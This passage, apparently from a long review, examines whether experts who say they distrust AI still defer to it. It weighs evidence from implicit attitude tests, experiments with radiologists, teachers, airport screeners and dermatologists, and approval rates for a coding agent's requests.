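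Cummins and Hussey compared six implicit measures, each with over 6,000 participants, and calculated the proportion of people whose scores they could distinguish from neutral. That proportion was 49 percentage points lower for the affect misattribution procedure than for the IAT, the most precise of the six.

Defenders of the IAT largely concede this point. Two psychologists who have worked for Project Implicit, which runs the main IAT website, write that the test "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes" (quoted on Replication Index, a blog by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack). However, random errors cancel out in averages, so researchers could measure the mean score of 400 engineers precisely. They could also use longer tests. By the standard formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises its reliability to 0.67.

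### What the tests measure

A precise score would still be hard to interpret, because sorting speed depends on more than attitudes. According to *The role of recoding in implicit social cognition*, Meissner and Rothermund proposed that three processes contribute to responses on the IAT: associations, the effort to be accurate, and simplifying the task, which they call recoding. For example, someone might notice that war drones and nasty words both stand out, and then sort every item by whether it stands out. This person would be fast when AI shares a key with bad words, and would appear to dislike AI.

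People also differ in how well they overcome their associations. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, lists this ability among the things that affect scores. Two engineers with equally strong associations could therefore get different D scores because one is better at overcoming them.

*The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (Sherman and Klein, 2021) traces much of the confusion in the field to assumptions about how measures, attitudes, mental processes and automaticity relate. Measuring an attitude indirectly doesn't make it a separate attitude, just as a person's wealth is the same whether one estimates it from a tax return or from the car outside.

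The word "implicit" makes it easy to mistake different scores for different attitudes. Cummins and Hussey endorse a criticism they credit to Corneille and Hütter, that implicit measures have little in common except that they are indirect. Different implicit measures correlate weakly at best. An engineer could easily seem to trust AI on the IAT, distrust it on the affect misattribution procedure and be neutral on a questionnaire. Those scores wouldn't necessarily mean that he had three different attitudes to AI.

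Schimmack has made the most sustained case against the third claim, that the implicit attitude is separate from the stated one. If the two are separate, different implicit tests of the same attitude should agree with each other in ways that self-reports cannot account for. In *The Implicit Association Test*, Schimmack (2021) examined several studies that measured attitudes by more than one method. He found little or no evidence of such agreement. In a 2026 post on Replication Index, he adds that IAT scores and self-reports about race correlate highly once one corrects for measurement error.

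A published reply, *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021), defends the IAT as a measure of how people respond without intention or control. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that automatic and stated attitudes are separate, since one attitude could produce both a quick response and a considered one. In *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), Schimmack answers another critic, who suggested that the tests can be useful even if they measure the same thing as self-reports. Schimmack says the tests improve predictions too little to be of practical use.

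The Project Implicit psychologists say that many people are surprised by their results and even resist them, which would be odd if the test only measured what people already thought of themselves. Schimmack replies that an inaccurate score would also surprise people. He is right, so their surprise can't show which side is correct.

Experiments that push implicit and stated attitudes apart provide better evidence that the two are distinct. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, designed four studies to create new attitudes in 4,448 participants, with the implicit and stated attitudes shifting in opposite directions. Some participants ended up with conflicting attitudes. The kind of split the hidden-trust thesis requires therefore seems possible, at least briefly and in a laboratory.

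The philosopher Edouard Machery has suggested instead that an attitude is a trait, like courage, and not a single mental state. A soldier can be steady under fire but afraid of dentists without having two separate traits. Similarly, the engineer's quick sorting and his survey answers could both reflect one mixed attitude towards AI.

### Whether people know their own scores

People in one study predicted fairly well which of their implicit preferences would be strongest, although hidden trust is usually assumed to be unknown to the person who has it. In 2014, Hahn and colleagues tested whether implicit attitudes are unconscious by asking people to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. The tests compared social groups, such as children with adults and celebrities with ordinary people. The median correlation between a person's five predictions and five scores was 0.65, according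 to Goedderz and Hahn (2024) in *Awareness and Calibration*.

The result has held up in replications. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 of them and found an average correlation of 0.56 after correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online.

Participants seem to have been reporting more than what everyone knows about their culture. Hahn and colleagues found that people's own predictions matched their scores better than a randomly chosen participant's predictions did. Goedderz and Hahn repeated the exercise with baked goods, about which there is less cultural consensus. They had 105 people recruited at a German university predict how they would react to croissants, cake, crispbread and other items compared with plain bread. These predictions were about as accurate as those that people had made about their reactions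 to social groups.

The predictions might still be inferences from conscious opinions. A person who knows she loves croissants can guess the result of a croissant test without sensing any automatic reaction. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris tested this possibility by making participants' implicit and stated attitudes diverge. Participants' predictions were then either unrelated to their implicit scores or accurate only for people whose two attitudes agreed.

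A sceptical reviewer who automatically trusts AI would have conflicting attitudes, so Hahn's results do not rule out trust that the reviewer can't detect. If reviewers could detect it, an employer could ask them about their first reaction to the AI's answer and would have little need for an implicit test.

Awareness causes a different problem for the affect misattribution procedure, which is supposed to work because people don't realise that the picture has influenced their rating of the Chinese character. Critics have found that the effect is much larger in people who report having been influenced, or having rated the pictures on purpose. If a sceptical engineer deliberately rates every character that follows a picture of AI as unpleasant, he is only repeating his survey answer. Defenders reply that a large effect may itself make people notice the influence. In support, they report that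 pictures that evoked stronger feelings made participants more likely to wrongly attribute their ratings to the characters.

### Predicting behaviour

If implicit attitudes matter for review, they should help predict what people do. Three meta-analyses have pooled studies to measure how well IAT scores correlate with behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues published the first of these in 2009, followed by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* and Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*.

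| Meta-analysis | Topics | Participants | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues | All, including politics and shopping | 14,900 | 0.27 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 5,433 | 0.15 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Social groups of all kinds | 36,071 | about 0.10 |

Some of the decline comes from which results the researchers counted. Greenwald and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for attitudes to Black and White people, but they included only results for which they expected a positive relationship. Oswald and colleagues also included many results for which no theory predicted a positive relationship. In the 2009 analysis, self-reports predicted better than the IAT, with an average correlation of 0.36, though they predicted less well on sensitive topics, where people may hide their views.

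For reviewers, it matters more whether an implicit score adds anything to what they say. Kurdi and colleagues estimated small separate contributions of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. In another post on Replication Index, Schimmack objects that the 0.14 applies to a hypothetical IAT without measurement error. Using the same data, he estimated the contribution of real IATs about race at 0.08.

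The correlations vary widely around the average. Kurdi and colleagues calculated that 90% of true correlations should lie between −0.14 and 0.32. Correlations averaged 0.37 in the thirteen samples with the best-matched tests and behaviour, compared with 0.02 in the six worst-matched. Most studies were also far too small. The median sample had 40 people, but detecting a correlation of 0.10 with 80% probability takes nearly 800.

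In *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, Gawronski (2019) argues that some critics rely on selected findings and ignore the wider literature. Defenders of implicit tests also point out that small effects can add up. If automatic trust correlated with accepting wrong answers at 0.10, about 53% of reviewers with above-average automatic trust would accept more wrong answers than average, compared with 47% of the others. That difference might matter to a company with ten thousand reviewers, but the test would be almost useless for deciding which of them to retrain.

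Two other findings by Kurdi and colleagues count against the hidden-trust thesis more directly. First, their meta-analysis did not find that implicit attitudes best predict behaviour people can't easily control, such as how far away they sit from someone, although many theories imply that they should. If this also holds for AI, an IAT would predict a reviewer's careful decisions about as well as hasty ones. Second, implicit measures predicted behaviour better in studies where they agreed more closely with what people said. They therefore seem to work worst when the two disagree, which is the situation the thesis depends on.

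### Changing behaviour

A correlation between implicit scores and bad approvals would not show that automatic trust causes bad approvals. Engineers who have worked with a good AI system for years might associate it with success and also check it less, without one causing the other. Researchers can test for causation by changing people's implicit scores and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

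*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit scores, with 87,418 participants in total. The most effective procedures linked concepts, gave people goals or taxed their mental resources. These procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. When behaviour did change, the change in implicit scores did not explain it.

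Lai (2018), in *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?*, considers several explanations. Implicit attitudes may not cause the behaviour. Some of the procedures may have changed how people performed on the test but not their attitudes. For example, someone trying to remember a long number may sort words differently without thinking any differently about AI. The changes may also have been too small or too brief to affect behaviour, and measurement error makes a causal chain harder to detect. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't prove that implicit attitudes have no effect on behaviour, but a hospital would have no good reason to spend money on lowering its radiologists' automatic trust in the hope of better readings.

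### Problems particular to AI

The standard IAT compares AI with humans, so it might predict choices between the two better than decisions about AI alone. Kurdi and colleagues found that IAT scores correlated with behaviour at about 0.13 to 0.15 when the behaviour involved a comparison between two groups, and at 0.05 to 0.09 when it involved only one. The test might therefore help predict whether a doctor would rather consult software or a colleague, but most reviewers don't make that kind of choice because they see only the AI's answer.

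Words like "lovely" and "nasty" also measure liking rather than trust, and a person can have one without the other. An engineer may enjoy working with a cheerful chatbot but never merge its code unread, or may dislike using a program that he trusts to find bugs.

The zero points of both scales are also arbitrary. A D score of 0 means participants completed two sorting tasks equally quickly, which can depend on the pictures used. The middle of a five-point opinion scale means whatever a participant takes "neutral" to mean. Researchers therefore can't simply subtract one score from the other.

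Researchers often standardise the two scores by measuring how far each person is from the group's average, but this changes what a discrepancy between them means. Suppose the average opinion of AI is 3.9 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the average IAT score (D) is 0.50 in favour of humans, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A woman rates AI 3 and has a D score of 0.25 in favour of humans. By ordinary cut-offs, her stated opinion is neutral and her IAT score favours humans, so her implicit attitude to AI is less favourable than her stated one. But her stated opinion is 1.0 standard deviations below average, while her D score is 0.6 standard deviations more favourable to AI than average, so on the standardised scores she trusts AI more than she admits.

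Fietta and colleagues got opposite results from the same participants using two methods. By their cut-offs, 704 of the 723 people with a discrepancy were less favourable to AI on the implicit test than in their stated opinion. When they standardised the scores, they reported that most people had a small discrepancy, especially towards being more favourable on the implicit test. A possible scoring error makes the second result uncertain, but the example shows that standardising can reverse the direction without such an error. A researcher who wanted to find hidden trust in AI could therefore do so by choosing to standardise the scores.

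The two measures that Fietta and colleagues used also covered different things, so the scores could differ without any split in the person.

### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires about trust have problems too, though critics sometimes judge implicit tests against them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cite a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology. They examined the most widely used one, the Trust in Automation Scale, which asks people to rate twelve statements from 1 to 7.

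In McGrath and colleagues' first study, 270 participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. Trust in the medical app averaged 4.7 when it had performed well and 2.7 when it hadn't, so the scale responds to evidence. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the study measured intentions, not behaviour, and participants had only read about the systems. Someone who agrees that "I can trust the system" will naturally agree a minute later that they would follow its recommendation, but this doesn't show whether they would check its answer at the end of a long shift.

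Some of the statements fit sceptical experts poorly. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises a person's trust score, so an engineer who uses an AI agent every day and has learned to doubt it can score half a point higher for his experience alone. Agreeing with "I am wary of the system" lowers the score, but a radiologist may be wary because her job requires it, whatever she thinks of the software. Statistical analysis sorted the statements into two groups, trust and distrust, with wariness belonging partly to both. A single average can therefore give the same score to someone with no opinion and someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the system.

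People also use the labels on scales differently. Goedderz and Hahn found that participants tended to call a preference between social groups "mild" when they would have called an equally strong food preference "moderate" or "strong". Experts might instead overstate their doubts about AI. In a profession that admires scepticism, an engineer who expects an agent to be right 90% of the time may say he distrusts it, while someone else with the same expectation says he trusts it. The engineer's approvals would then seem to contradict his stated distrust, even though both reflect the same expectation.

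### A study that could show a split in experts

A better study would start with behaviour that experts' stated beliefs can't explain, and use an implicit test only to help explain it. For example, researchers could recruit 300 radiologists who say they doubt a particular AI system for reading scans.

The researchers ask each radiologist how many out of 100 findings are correct for the system and for a typical colleague. They offer bets to check that the answers are sincere. A radiologist who says the system is right 60% of the time but would rather bet on its next answer than on a lottery with a 75% chance of winning doesn't believe her own figure. The implicit test also measures whether she expects findings from each source to be correct. Each finding appears on the screen labeled "AI" or "colleague", and she has less than a second to press "right" or "wrong" before seeing the scan. She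 takes this test on two days so that the researchers can estimate its reliability.

The radiologists then read 200 scans with advice, half of it labelled "AI" and half "colleague". The researchers use only scans on which the system and a human reader independently gave the same answer, so both labels are true. For each scan, half of the radiologists see the AI label and the rest see the colleague label. The researchers tell the radiologists, truthfully, that both sources are right on 80% of these scans, and ask whether they believe it.

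Biopsies have established the right answers, and the AI's advice is wrong on 40 scans. The radiologists had read the same scans without advice some weeks earlier. The researchers count a radiologist's acceptance of wrong advice only if the radiologist had avoided that error when working alone, because otherwise the scan may have been too hard.

The radiologists earn a bonus for each right answer, which gives them a reason to resist bad advice. On half of the scans, they also have to remember a seven-digit number. If they trust the AI automatically, they should still lean toward its advice despite the bonus and the memory task.

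The main result is the label gap, which is the share of wrong answers labelled "AI" that a radiologist accepts minus the share labelled "colleague" that she accepts. If sceptics accept 26% of the errors labelled "AI" and 20% of those labelled "colleague", the gap is six percentage points. If the gap persists despite the bonus and the memory task, in people who sincerely rate the AI no higher than a colleague, their behaviour would contradict their stated beliefs.

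To link the gap to a stored attitude, the researchers would also need to show that it is larger in radiologists whose quick judgements favour the AI more. They would have to correct for measurement error in the stated estimates, as Kurdi and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, quick judgements could seem to add information only because they are a second noisy measurement of the same belief. A follow-up experiment could test causation by creating conflicting attitudes to an unfamiliar AI system, as Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris did with other things, and checking whether the gap changes.

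The researchers should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan before they collect data. They should include their definition of a sceptic and their method of comparing scores, since the choice of method can reverse the direction of a split. They should also state the smallest gap that would matter, such as three percentage points.

Suppose each radiologist has about 15 usable errors under each label and accepts about a fifth of them, and the true gap varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of ten points. The average gap would then have a margin of error of about two points. If the whole interval fell below three points, for example from −2 to 2, the thesis would be false for these radiologists and this task, whatever their IAT scores. They might still accept many wrong answers, but no more readily from an AI than from a colleague.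 Researchers would have to repeat the study with rarer errors before extending that conclusion to ordinary practice, because advice that is wrong on one scan in five may keep people more alert than they are at work.

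## What experts do when they review AI output

To show that experts defer to AI systems they doubt, an experiment needs real experts, a record of what those experts think of the system, and output that the researchers know is wrong. The experiments so far are simpler than the proposed study of 300 radiologists, and most lack one of these things or measure it poorly. They show that wrong advice often misleads experts, but it is much less clear whether it misleads experts who distrust the system, and whether it does so because it comes from an AI system.

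### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared doctors' opinions of AI advice with how they used it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases and saw a suggested diagnosis for each, but two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, though some doctors read that theirs came from an AI system and others read that theirs came from an experienced radiologist.

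The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnoses. Radiologists diagnosed about nine in ten cases correctly when the advice was right and about half when it was wrong. So the radiologists, who had the most expertise, expressed doubt about AI but apparently followed its advice as much as a colleague's.

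This result doesn't suggest a hidden trust in AI, although it looks like the gap between stated doubt and behaviour on which the argument depends. Someone with such a trust should accept more errors from an AI system than from a colleague, and the radiologists showed no clear sign of doing so, though with only two wrong suggestions per doctor, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Gaube and colleagues suspect that the suggestions anchored doctors to a diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it, which could happen whoever made the suggestion.

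The experiment also doesn't identify individual sceptics, because each radiologist saw only one label and the doubt is a difference between two groups' average ratings. Gaube and colleagues add that this difference may have been too small to affect diagnoses, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought, perhaps because they gave answers they considered respectable. If the ratings didn't reflect their views, the doubts were not sincere and the argument's first premise is false.

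The variation in how easily radiologists were misled was close to what chance alone would produce. About 28% got both of the two cases where they received wrong advice wrong, and about 28% got both right. If every radiologist had a 50% probability of error on each of these cases, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right.

Doctors also felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice. This could be a sign of the conflict between alief and belief that Gendler describes. It could equally be that they thought the suggested diagnosis was only slightly more likely than the alternatives and reasonably chose it.

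In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, every experience group chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose correctly 46% of the time and inexperienced ones only 20%. However, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. This gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and those who followed it afterwards may have trusted it openly.

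*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

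These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians who saw the original recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group. Only half of their cases contained errors, so their accuracy on those cases may have been nearly 30 percentage points lower. But the trial measured the physicians' diagnoses, not their opinions of AI, and a physician who has learned to criticise a language model's answers does not necessarily distrust them.

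Neither this trial nor the X-ray experiment included a group that worked without advice, so the harm from wrong advice is hard to measure. If the physicians would have chosen the right diagnosis in 76% of cases on their own, the wrong recommendations did not lower their overall accuracy, and the physicians only lacked the help that the other group received.

### Teachers who correct an AI's grades

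*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that experts sometimes treat an AI's mistakes more gently than a colleague's. In the experiment, 1,339 working teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers, the 5 was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. For others, it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, then asked what grade the work should get.

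A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away when correcting a colleague and 1.6 points away when correcting an algorithm. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, compared with about 14% from the raw averages. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors, since they fell well short of the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake.

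On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers were on average neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03) and mildly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou on the contrast: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

But much of the teachers' distrust was ethical and had little to do with accuracy. Of the written comments that expressed reservations, three in four raised ethical concerns, such as whether an AI system would take account of a student's illness. A teacher can think that machines shouldn't grade children and still believe that they count marks correctly, in which case accepting the AI's 5 would not contradict any doubt the teacher had stated.

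After grading, the teachers also rated the original grader's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect operates through another, Goulas and colleagues estimated that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version. On their account, teachers took the AI's severity as a sign of competence and so let its grade stand. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." If this is right, the teachers deferred because of a belief they were willing to state, so their behavior can be explained without assuming a hidden attitude.

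The published figures fit this explanation badly. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader, and a low opinion makes people correct more, that lower opinion should have led them to correct the AI more than the colleague. The analysis could produce the reported result from those ratings only if teachers who thought less of the grader were more likely to leave its harsh grade alone, which is the reverse of the explanation. Teachers also rated the grader after deciding whether to correct it, so some may have called it able to justify having agreed with it.

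Two other facts favour open belief as the explanation. The label's effect was 0.49 points among teachers who rated themselves highly competent with technology, and was not clearly different from zero among the rest. People who are comfortable with technology seem more likely to trust AI openly than secretly, although Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain. Also, nobody told the teachers that the two sources were equally accurate, so a sincere belief that software applies a marking scheme consistently would have been enough to produce the effect.

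The incentives were also weak. Each teacher graded one piece of work, and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity whatever grade the teacher chose.

### Alarms that mislead people who distrust them

Airport security screeners are a closer example of reviewers who call a machine unreliable but still make mistakes because of it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the work of 99 professional screeners who had 15 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. Software drew a red frame around possible explosives. It marked 75% of the bombs, but 32 of its 80 alarms were wrong.

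The researchers told the screeners how often the software raised false alarms and warned them that it might mark a harmless area in a bag that had a gun or knife somewhere else. Afterwards, the screeners' trust in the software averaged only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet the knife detection rate was about eight percentage points lower among those who had received misleading alarms of this kind than among those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. Guns, which are easier to see, were less of a problem.

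The screeners agreed with far more of the software's correct alarms than its wrong ones and recognised many of the misleading ones, so they were not accepting every alarm. A screener could inspect the marked area, rightly decide that it held no bomb, and then miss the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the alarm may cause people to stop searching too soon. They could do this without trusting the software, which was designed to detect only explosives. Even a radiologist who deeply distrusted her software could make the same kind of error by checking a marked spot carefully and overlooking a tumour elsewhere.

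It is unclear whether more distrust would have helped. Huegli and colleagues found almost identical average trust between the groups, but this does not show whether the most distrustful screeners missed fewer knives. The effect may also be larger in airports, because people find it harder to spot things that rarely appear. In the experiment, 24% of bags contained a prohibited item, compared with about 2% to 4% in airports, which add artificial threats to maintain that rate.

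A US Army study tested whether a person's stated trust predicts what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators carried out four simulated flying tasks at once, such as tracking a target and answering communications, and could hand any of them to automation. They answered a questionnaire about their general trust in technology at the start, and another about this automation after each of four five-minute trials.

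Neither kind of trust predicted how much the aviators used the automation. Task and workload mattered more. Aviators handed over tracking more often than communications, and accepted more of the system's offers of help when they felt busier. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, possibly because both seemed good enough or five minutes gave them little chance to notice the difference.

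Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, but 17 people are too few to establish that the two are not linked. With that sample size, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.24, the study would fail to detect it about 85% of the time. Even a real gap could be reasonable. Aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, so one with serious doubts might still hand over a task when there were three others to do. The aviators were also not reviewing finished output, and the study did not measure whether they overlooked the automation's errors.

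### Experts who act on their doubts

The 223 dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues relied on AI too little. They judged whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong on five of the 24 cases and told the dermatologists it was right about 80% of the time. The dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only 10% of their errors when it was right.

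The AI's help raised the experts' accuracy from about 63% to 65%, but they would have reached 79% by copying its answer every time. Over the whole experiment, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 82 times, and kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 1,245 times. The argument's second premise, that experts defer more than the evidence warrants, was therefore false of this group as a whole.

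The scoring somewhat exaggerates the dermatologists' reluctance to follow the AI. They answered on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after the AI had correctly called a lesion malignant would still be marked wrong. But such large changes must have been rare, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer.

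The dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI followed it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on it less. However, trust explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance (a correlation of 0.24). Küper and colleagues give figures above 20% for their measures of appropriate reliance, but their test statistics imply 4% to 6%. Measurement error makes the connection look somewhat weaker than it is, but a dermatologist's opinion of the AI would still be of little use for predicting that person's decisions.

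An experiment on matching faces found a somewhat stronger connection, though not in experts. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) recruited 160 people online. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then, for different pairs, with answers from a simulated face-recognition system. The researchers told participants the system was right 95% of the time and asked whether they trusted it before they used it.

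With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. People who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in themselves achieved more of their possible improvement (a correlation of 0.32). The 30 who said they did not trust it typically gained 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for the others.

The doubters' gains suggest that they accepted some of the system's answers. Learning that a system is right 95% of the time is a good reason to use it, so their acceptance isn't a sign of hidden trust. If anything, the doubters should have used it more, since people's confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to how well they did alone. Only 12 of the 160 participants expected to do better than 95% with the system's help, and the average prediction was 82%. Carragher and colleagues infer that people may have known they would overrule correct answers. The system made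 only two errors in 40 pairs, so the experiment provides much more evidence about under-reliance than about over-reliance.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI agreed with its recommendations less often. In two others, clinicians accepted advice more readily if they thought it came from a person. One study found that prior attitudes made no difference. Five studies compared the attitudes of experts and non-experts, and four of these found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. The evidence on behaviour was more mixed. Experts agreed with AI less often in five studies, but five others found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

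Experts can disagree with AI more often without being better at spotting its mistakes. A sceptical radiologist who rejects a fifth of the AI's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones would catch as many errors by rejecting a fifth of all its answers at random. None of the 45 studies tested whether clinicians' prior attitudes affected their performance. Only five measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

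### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

| Study | Reviewers | When researchers asked about trust or quality | Wrong AI output | Own answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other doctors | With each case | 2 of 8 suggestions | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Not among the outcomes | 3 of 6 cases | Not required |
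| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | After grading | The only grade shown | No |
| Huegli and colleagues | 99 airport screeners | After the task | 32 of 80 alarms | No |
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 Army aviators | Before the task and after each trial | Automation 70% or 90% reliable | Does not apply |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | After the task | 5 of 24 answers | Yes |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 online volunteers | Before and after using the system | 2 of 40 answers | No |

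Only the dermatologists had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had to form a view before they could defer. Reviewers who start from the AI's output, as most people who check code or draft reports do, may therefore be worse at resisting wrong advice than the dermatologists were. But the tasks and participants also differed, so the order may not be the whole explanation.

When experts are asked about trust after reviewing AI output, their stated doubt may also follow from what they did during the review. A screener who has just dealt with 32 wrong alarms has good reason to give the software a low rating, but she may have trusted it more at the start. A dermatologist who has rejected most of the AI's advice may report low trust to be consistent with those decisions.

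Some of the conflict arises because researchers are answering two different questions: whether doubters rely on AI less than other people do, and whether they still rely on it too much. Suppose 50 radiologists who doubt a system accept 30% of its errors, and 50 who trust it accept 50%. A researcher who correlates trust with reliance will correctly conclude that attitudes predict behaviour. Another, who looks only at the doubters, will also be right to conclude that they accept nearly a third of the errors despite their doubts.

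Even the second finding would not show that the doubters secretly trust AI. They might have made half of those errors without any advice, and they might have accepted just as many from a colleague. Only the doctor and teacher experiments in the table varied the label on the advice. The doctors' diagnoses did not differ significantly between labels, and the teachers' grades differed by 0.3 points in one of two versions. These results are weak evidence for the fourth premise, that deference expresses a stored trust in AI.

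### Approving a coding agent's requests

In software, the evidence for deference often consists of approval rates, such as the 97% Anthropic reports for its coding agent's permission requests. Such a rate is very weak evidence of how carefully people review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A careful engineer rejects those five, along with 25 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently, and so approves 97%. A careless engineer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but has about a 14% chance of stopping at least one of the dangerous requests.

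Quick approval doesn't always mean that a reviewer is deferring to the AI. An engineer can see in less than a second that a request to list the files in a folder is harmless. She may also approve an edit she doubts because she can easily undo it, and postpone her judgement until she runs the tests.

Anthropic's users also reject 39% of the plans that the same agent proposes. If they generally accepted whatever it produced, they would probably reject fewer. They seem to be most critical where a mistake would waste the most work. But some users may reject a plan only because they have thought of a different feature to build, so the 39% is not a count of errors caught.

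Surveys in which developers say they distrust AI tools are similarly ambiguous. Mishra (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, quotes an article on one such survey, which found that AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" lead to more debugging. Developers who complain of this have clearly found faults in the AI's code, but they may have found them either by reading it closely or only after they had accepted it and the program broke. Mishra also describes research in which workers with more expertise put more mental effort into using generative AI. That counts against the idea that experts accept its output without checking it, although effort does not guarantee that they find the errors.

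A planted error is more informative than an approval rate because the researchers know the right response. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of the paid testers caught the dangerous command. If the testers resembled the developers in Stack Overflow's survey, 46% of them distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. Even if every tester who caught the command was one of these doubters, only 30% of the doubters would have caught it (13.6 / 46), and the other 70% would have approved it.

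If the comparison is fair, most people who doubted the agent still let a dangerous command through. They may have trusted it more than they would admit, or they may have stopped reading after dozens of harmless requests on a project that wasn't theirs. Attributing the same commands to a human colleague would help show which explanation is right.

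## Whether warnings and instructions to distrust AI work

If reviewers defer to AI automatically, giving them reasons to doubt it should change what they say about it more than whether they accept its work. Comparing sceptical experts with trusting ones is a poor test of this, because the two groups may also differ in experience or skill. Experimenters can avoid that problem by randomly choosing which participants receive a warning about the AI or an instruction to distrust it. Several have done this, mostly with laypeople, and the results are mixed.

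### An instruction to stay cautious

Peters and Scharlau ran four experiments, using a laboratory and an online version of two tasks, with 61 laboratory and 70 online participants. In one task, people sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other, they distinguished real photographs from AI-generated images. Everyone first classified 216 images alone, then classified them again in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and then 90% again until the end.

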